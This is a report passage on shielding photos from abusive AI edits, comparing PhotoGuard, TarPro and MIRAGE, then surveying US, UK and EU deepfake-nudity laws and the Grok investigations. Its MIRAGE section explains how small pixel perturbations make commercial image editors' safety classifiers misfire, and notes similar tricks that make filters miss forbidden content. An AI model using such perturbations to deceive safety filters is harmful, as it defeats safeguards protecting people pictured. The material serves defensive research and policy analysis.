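In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) tested PhotoGuard and three other perturbations and concluded that routine online processing, such as compression, isn't usually enough to undo them. However, in that part of the study they measured how far the processed photo differed from the original and didn't give it to an AI editor. Their result suggests that the perturbations survive, but it doesn't show that an abusive edit would fail.

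The BODYBENCH results could overstate how well the protections work. The researchers used an old open model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, because all four protections were designed for it, and they expect worse results on newer models. The software that measures nudity and skin also sometimes mislabels bare skin as clothing, apparently because of the perturbations.

### Blocking only harmful edits

PhotoGuard tries to spoil every edit, including the harmless ones. Shen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *TarPro*, tried to be more selective. They treat a harmful request as a harmless one with something added, for example a request for a desert background that also asks for nudity. They trained a network to alter photos with two goals:

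- If someone makes the harmful request, the editor should produce only the harmless part, here the desert.
- If someone makes the harmless request, the result should be the same as it would be without protection.

TarPro changes each colour value by at most 8, half of PhotoGuard's original limit. Shen and colleagues tested it on three older open editors, and ran PhotoGuard with TarPro's limit for comparison. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced nudity, gore or other unsafe content, and the structural similarity (SSIM) between harmless edits of protected and unprotected photos.

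| Editor | Unsafe, no protection | Unsafe, PhotoGuard | Unsafe, TarPro | Harmless edits, PhotoGuard | Harmless edits, TarPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 49% | 34% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| MagicBrush | 51% | 48% | 9% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| HQ-Edit | 47% | 85% | 11% | 0.45 | 0.63 |

TarPro did much better than PhotoGuard on both measures, although it still altered the results of harmless edits on HQ-Edit considerably. PhotoGuard nearly doubled the share of unsafe pictures on HQ-Edit, which is more evidence that spoiling an edit doesn't necessarily make it safe.

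A 10% failure rate is still high for the person in the photo, because an abuser can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an abuser who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The tests also used synthetic portraits and an automatic safety checker, and only 20 people judged the results. TarPro also needs access to the editing model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't release.

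A deeper problem is that TarPro assumes a harmful request contains a harmful addition it can remove. A request to put someone in a bikini has no such addition, because only the lack of consent makes it abusive. TarPro wouldn't help with the fire on a real building either.

### Setting off the editor's own filter

*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters a photo so that a commercial editor's safety filter misclassifies it as forbidden content and blocks any edit, whatever the user asks for.

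The researchers couldn't examine the companies' filters, so they used eight open models that analyse pictures as stand-ins. The software adjusts the photo, again by at most 16 per colour value, until these models score it as similar to sexually explicit material. People still see the original scene. The researchers hoped that a change that worked on all eight models would also work on a filter they had never seen.

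In the final tests, on 10 June 2026, they used 148 pictures and current editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| Protection | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| MIRAGE | 100% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The figures measure how often the edit failed, either because the editor refused or, for PhotoGuard, because an AI judge found the result unsuccessful. On the 48 pictures from a collection of photos of people, MIRAGE stopped every edit on all three services.

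Imitating violent pictures instead of sexual ones worked much less well on Gemini, which refused only 27% of those 48 photos, but Grok still refused 96%. The Gemini result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that commercial filters react most strongly to sexual pictures.

MIRAGE's changes to a photo can be visible at full strength. The protection worked 75% to 90% of the time when each colour value could change by up to 8, but only 17% to 50% of the time when the limit was 4. Protecting one photo takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, so an album of 100 would take 25 hours. The protection survived compression and screenshots, and it still worked about three-quarters of the time after the harshest everyday change the researchers simulated. A skilled attacker with access to open models could cut the refusal rate to between 6% and 11%.

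The companies can also weaken the protection without meaning to. Results on Grok varied considerably between early and mid-June, and the researchers suspect unannounced updates. The owner of a photo can't strengthen the protection on copies that other people have already saved.

MIRAGE does not protect a photo that someone edits on a private computer with no safety filter. The researchers combined it with a PhotoGuard-style change to the photo that also spoiled edits by one open model. However, they published only a few examples, and the photo's owner would have to guess which model an abuser would use.

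### What MIRAGE means for filter design

MIRAGE works only if a company rejects uploads that look forbidden, regardless of the requested edit. If the company instead judges how much the edit changes the photo's score, MIRAGE no longer protects the photo and might make an abusive edit easier. Suppose a protected photo of a clothed colleague scores 0.90 for nudity because MIRAGE triggers a false alarm, and an edited version that undresses her scores 0.95. The rise of 0.05 is below the 0.20 limit in the earlier example, so the edit would pass. A before-and-after check therefore needs a separate limit on nudity in finished pictures of real people.

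Every refusal that MIRAGE causes for a harmless edit is also an over-refusal. Parents who protect a family beach photo can keep an unaltered copy for their own edits, but a grandparent who has only the published version couldn't brighten it. The refusal might also count against the grandparent's account, since some companies treat blocked requests as evidence of abuse. If the photo shows a child, making a classifier label it as sexually explicit could trigger a check for child abuse material.

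Nasery and colleagues expect companies to keep tolerating false alarms, because a harmful picture hurts them more than an unnecessary refusal. That may be true of nudity, but customers have complained about refusals, and Adobe made its filters less sensitive in response. Companies also have a security reason to fix the weakness MIRAGE relies on, because other researchers have used similar changes to make AI systems miss forbidden content. A filter that resisted both kinds of deception would work better, but MIRAGE would no longer work against it.

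Companies could openly give owners much the same protection by agreeing to recognise a watermark that means "do not edit the people in this photo". Tang and Bharati found that two of the four watermarks they tested kept, on average, more than 99% of their hidden message through ordinary processing. An editing service could refuse to change someone's clothes or body but still let the grandparent brighten the picture, and no one would be recorded as having uploaded pornography. The watermark would protect people only on services that chose to check for it.

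## What does the law prohibit: the picture, the tool or the intent?

Lawmakers can take that choice away from companies. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became US law in May 2025. Since then, the UK Parliament has created several offences, most recently in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The European Union has also since banned nudification systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

These laws use three methods. Criminal offences punish people who make or share a picture. Removal duties require platforms to take the picture down once someone reports it. Prevention duties require the company that supplies an AI editor to stop the editor from making the picture.

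A law directly affects how a company designs its filter only if it requires the company to prevent fakes. A company could run an editor with no filter and still comply with a law that punishes only the people who post fakes.

| Law | Who must comply | What decides the case | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US publishing offence | Anyone who publishes a picture | The finished picture, consent, and harm or intent to harm | In force since 19 May 2025 |
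| US removal duty | Platforms that host users' content | A valid request from the person shown | Deadline for compliance passed on 19 May 2026 |
| UK offences of creating and requesting | Anyone who makes or asks for a picture | The picture and the lack of consent | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| UK offence for nudification tools | Makers and suppliers of tools | What the tool seems to be for, and the steps taken against abuse | In force since 29 June 2026 |
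| EU ban | Providers and professional users | The system's purpose and safeguards, and whether the edit adds exposure | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

### United States: the published picture

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to "knowingly publish" certain intimate pictures of a person, real or fake. All 50 states already had laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), but many don't cover pictures made with AI, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

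The Act calls a fake a "digital forgery". A picture has to meet four conditions to be one:

- It is intimate. Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists genitals, the pubic area, the anus, female nipples and sexually explicit conduct.
- It shows an identifiable person, through a face, a likeness or another distinguishing feature such as a birthmark.
- Someone made it with AI or other technology, which includes altering a real photo.
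- A reasonable person who viewed it "as a whole" couldn't distinguish it from an authentic picture of that person.

The last condition is judged on the composite image. If a man uses AI to undress a colleague in her staff photo, it doesn't matter that her face is real and only the body is generated. But a clumsy fake falls outside the definition, and a defendant might argue that an image with a large "AI-generated" label does too. Most of the bikini pictures that flooded X in January are probably also excluded, because a bikini covers the listed body parts.

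Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime only if she didn't consent to its publication, she hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and the content isn't a matter of public concern. Consent to the making of a picture doesn't count as consent to its publication. The publisher must also have meant to cause harm, or the publication must have caused it. A man who posts the picture to amuse his friends can therefore be guilty if it damages his colleague's reputation. The maximum sentence is two years, or 18 months for threatening to publish a forgery. Someone who makes a forgery and keeps it to himself commits no offence under this Act.

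The removal duty applies to platforms that mainly host users' content. The person shown sends a signed request that identifies the picture, states a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. An editing tool that returns pictures privately to each user is probably not covered.

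### United Kingdom: making, asking and supplying

British law applies earlier, when someone makes the picture or asks for it. Parliament created both offences in June 2025, but the government hadn't yet brought them into force when the Grok scandal began. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin, says the scandal prompted the government to act. Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data (Use and Access) Bill* gives the starting date as 6 February 2026.

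The creation offence covers making a "purported intimate image" of another adult without that person's consent, even if the image is never published. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, body parts can count as exposed even when they are covered by underwear, so British law covers some pictures that the US definition leaves out. Requesting such an image is also an offence, so a prompt that a filter blocked could be evidence of a crime, which gives companies another reason to keep records of blocked requests.

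The tool offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a "thing" for generating such images, including a program or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for that purpose. A website that advertises undressing women in photos plainly meets this test. A general photo editor usually wouldn't, although its marketing could change that. The maximum sentence is three years, and managers who agreed to or connived at the offence are also guilty.

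A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent nonconsensual use. Separately, a service that stores users' uploads commits no offence if it didn't know an upload was a nudification tool and removes it promptly after finding out. A platform for sharing models could therefore lose this protection if it ignored a report, such as one from AI Forensics, that named particular apps.

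The 2026 Act also requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours and prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The clause in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) requires platforms to run "proportionate systems and processes" for this, so a regulator would look at the platform's system as well as individual failures. In September the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes.

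### European Union: the tool and what it changes

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lawmakers added the EU ban to the European Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council and the Parliament each put forward a version in March 2026.

The new text of the AI Act, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider may not put such a system on the market in two cases:

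1. Making these pictures is the system's intended purpose.
2. The pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

A provider that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A business that uses someone else's AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make such pictures, so an accidental nude doesn't count. The AI Act's duties for users don't cover private, non-professional use, so punishing a man who makes a fake nude of his colleague at home is left mainly to national criminal law.

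The most important provision for edits compares the image before and after. An edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts already shown nor changes the nature of any sexual activity. The European Union's examples of exempt edits include changing the background and improving the brightness or contrast. The ban therefore doesn't apply to the photographer who wants a wider backdrop for her nude portrait, even though the edited image is still a nude.

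Like any check that compares a picture before and after an edit, the ban would also allow an editor to brighten a man's copy of his former partner's intimate photo. Face swaps are less clear. Moving a colleague's face onto an existing nude doesn't expose more of the body, so a provider might claim the exemption. A regulator could answer that the system has generated a new intimate picture of the colleague. That seems the better reading, given the ban's purpose.

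The ban doesn't cover partial nudity as long as no intimate parts are visible, so it wouldn't cover most bikini edits. Systems designed to make intimate pictures can stay on the market if adults consent, but the provider has to offer a reliable way to collect and prove that consent, and a box for the user to tick is unlikely to be enough.

These rules on intimate pictures don't apply to the fire added to a real building. The AI Act deals with such fakes by requiring providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The size of the change matters here too, because the duty exempts standard editing assistance and systems that don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

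### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The EU comes closest to setting a standard for filters. Its regulation lists possible measures, including cleaning training data, training models to refuse, checking prompts, classifying content and detecting abusive users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden pictures, taking into account foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

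The regulation sets no minimum recall, and "reproducible" could mean several things. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of abusive attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A regulator could call that reproducible, and the provider could reply that no one else's filter does better. The reference to the state of the art means the standard should rise as filters improve. A company whose filter checks only the prompt would have trouble defending itself when its competitors also check the uploaded image and the result. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider will need test results, but OpenAI's and Google's public documents include none specifically on abusive edits of uploaded photos.

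The UK's "all reasonable steps" test is even vaguer because it lists no measures, and the defendant has to prove they met it. The Take It Down Act sets no standard for safeguards in image editors.

### Sexual images of children, and whether companies may test for them

The rules on children do not depend on consent. Under the Take It Down Act, publishing an intimate forgery of a minor is a crime if the publisher intends to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or sexually gratify anyone. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The Act leaves child pornography to older federal laws.

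In the UK, possessing a child sexual abuse image is illegal even if AI made all of it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on child sexual abuse material describes a further offence, approved by Parliament, for AI models optimised to produce such images. This offence also covers possessing such a model, whereas the one for adult nudification tools covers only making and supplying them. In August 2026 the official text of the section *Child sexual abuse image-generators* was still labelled "Prospective", meaning it wasn't yet in force.

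A separate EU provision bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, and the before-and-after exemption doesn't apply to that ban. Brightening an abuse picture of a child is therefore not exempt, even though brightening an intimate picture of an adult is.

These prohibitions also restrict testing. OpenAI says US law prevents it from trying to make a model produce this material. The EU ban makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, and its introduction mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a system. A company still needs that defence in the country where it runs the test. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting approved developers and child-safety organisations test whether models can produce this material.

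Companies can lawfully test an age classifier on ordinary photos of children and a nudity classifier on pictures of consenting adults. Good results on both wouldn't show how well the filter handles the combination.

Testing for adult nudification is easier because researchers can use AI-generated people, as Qiwei and colleagues did. The UK tool offence also has defences for Ofcom's online-safety work and for preventing or investigating crime.

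### The cases over Grok

The UK offences and the EU ban in the table all took effect after the January craze, so European regulators have relied on older laws about platforms and personal data. The US publishing offence was already in force, but it is hard to apply to Grok. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reads it as aimed at users who post pictures, not at platforms. On X, the user asked for the picture and Grok's account posted it, so a court would have to decide who "knowingly" published it.

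Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, protected users from it and took it down quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records that Ofcom also planned its own tests for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled.

Ofcom said in an update on 3 February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, where a user deals only with the chatbot. The Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search, Ofcom explained. MLex reported in April that AI chatbots were set to come under the rules on illegal content.

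Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when last updated on 14 October. Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional notice, which comes before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

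The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began a separate investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how xAI developed Grok and whether the company had safeguards against harmful edits that use personal data, so it is more directly relevant to filter design than Ofcom's case.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026) still treated it as a test of enforcement in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, and asked whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to apply the ones it has. If Grok breaks the new ban, the Commission's AI Office can also act under the AI Act. Its powers include inspecting a company's premises and ordering access to an AI system.

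In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI in January, and Ashley St. Clair, whose photos users had altered, sued the company the same month. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing, Clubic reported in June. The estimate doesn't mean that a court has found the company liable.

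### Objections and replies

The 48-hour deadline in the United States has drawn criticism for encouraging platforms to remove lawful pictures. Techdirt's *A Takedown Of The Take It Down Act* says that Senator Cory Booker delayed the bill over vague language and broad criminal penalties, and that the House passed it despite objections from civil liberties groups. The Act's text supports part of the criticism. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from claims, and the Act has no penalty of its own for false requests. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the offence of publishing a picture, but not to the duty to remove one. If a woman protests topless in the street, a newspaper can publish the photo without committing the offence, but she could still ask a platform to remove it.

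Supporters can reply that delay does harm too. In the audit described earlier, X went three weeks without removing any of the intimate images reported as nonconsensual. The Act also requires a signed request and penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform has some room to reject an obviously false request. A penalty for dishonest requests would answer the objection better than a longer deadline.

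Satire is a limited problem, because the EU ban excludes cartoonish and physically impossible bodies, and the US definition excludes anything that a reasonable person could tell from a real picture. Neither exclusion covers a realistic fake nude of a politician. A US defendant could argue that such an image concerns a public matter, but the EU ban has no exception for satire. The EU responds that the ban is narrow and protects the dignity and privacy of the person shown, and a satirist can make the same point without a convincing nude.

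Others think the laws do too little. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. They object that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal and leaves victims to find the pictures themselves. Their headline figure of one in six female members needs care, because they found live manipulated pictures of only eight women, about 3%. The other results include pages that advertise nudification tools beside a politician's name, and search records of pages that may no longer exist.

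Shultz and colleagues also want the ban to cover the misuse of downloadable models. The regulation already mentions open-source releases, but it requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider distributes the system. A provider can fix the next version of a model but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Companies that make general-purpose editors worry instead that a law against nudification will make them responsible for anything a determined user can produce. The EU still lets providers develop the underlying abilities and requires only reasonable safeguards. This protects careful companies but does less for their customers, because a provider risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover if it lets too many abusive edits through, but faces no penalty under the ban for refusing to widen the backdrop of a nude portrait.
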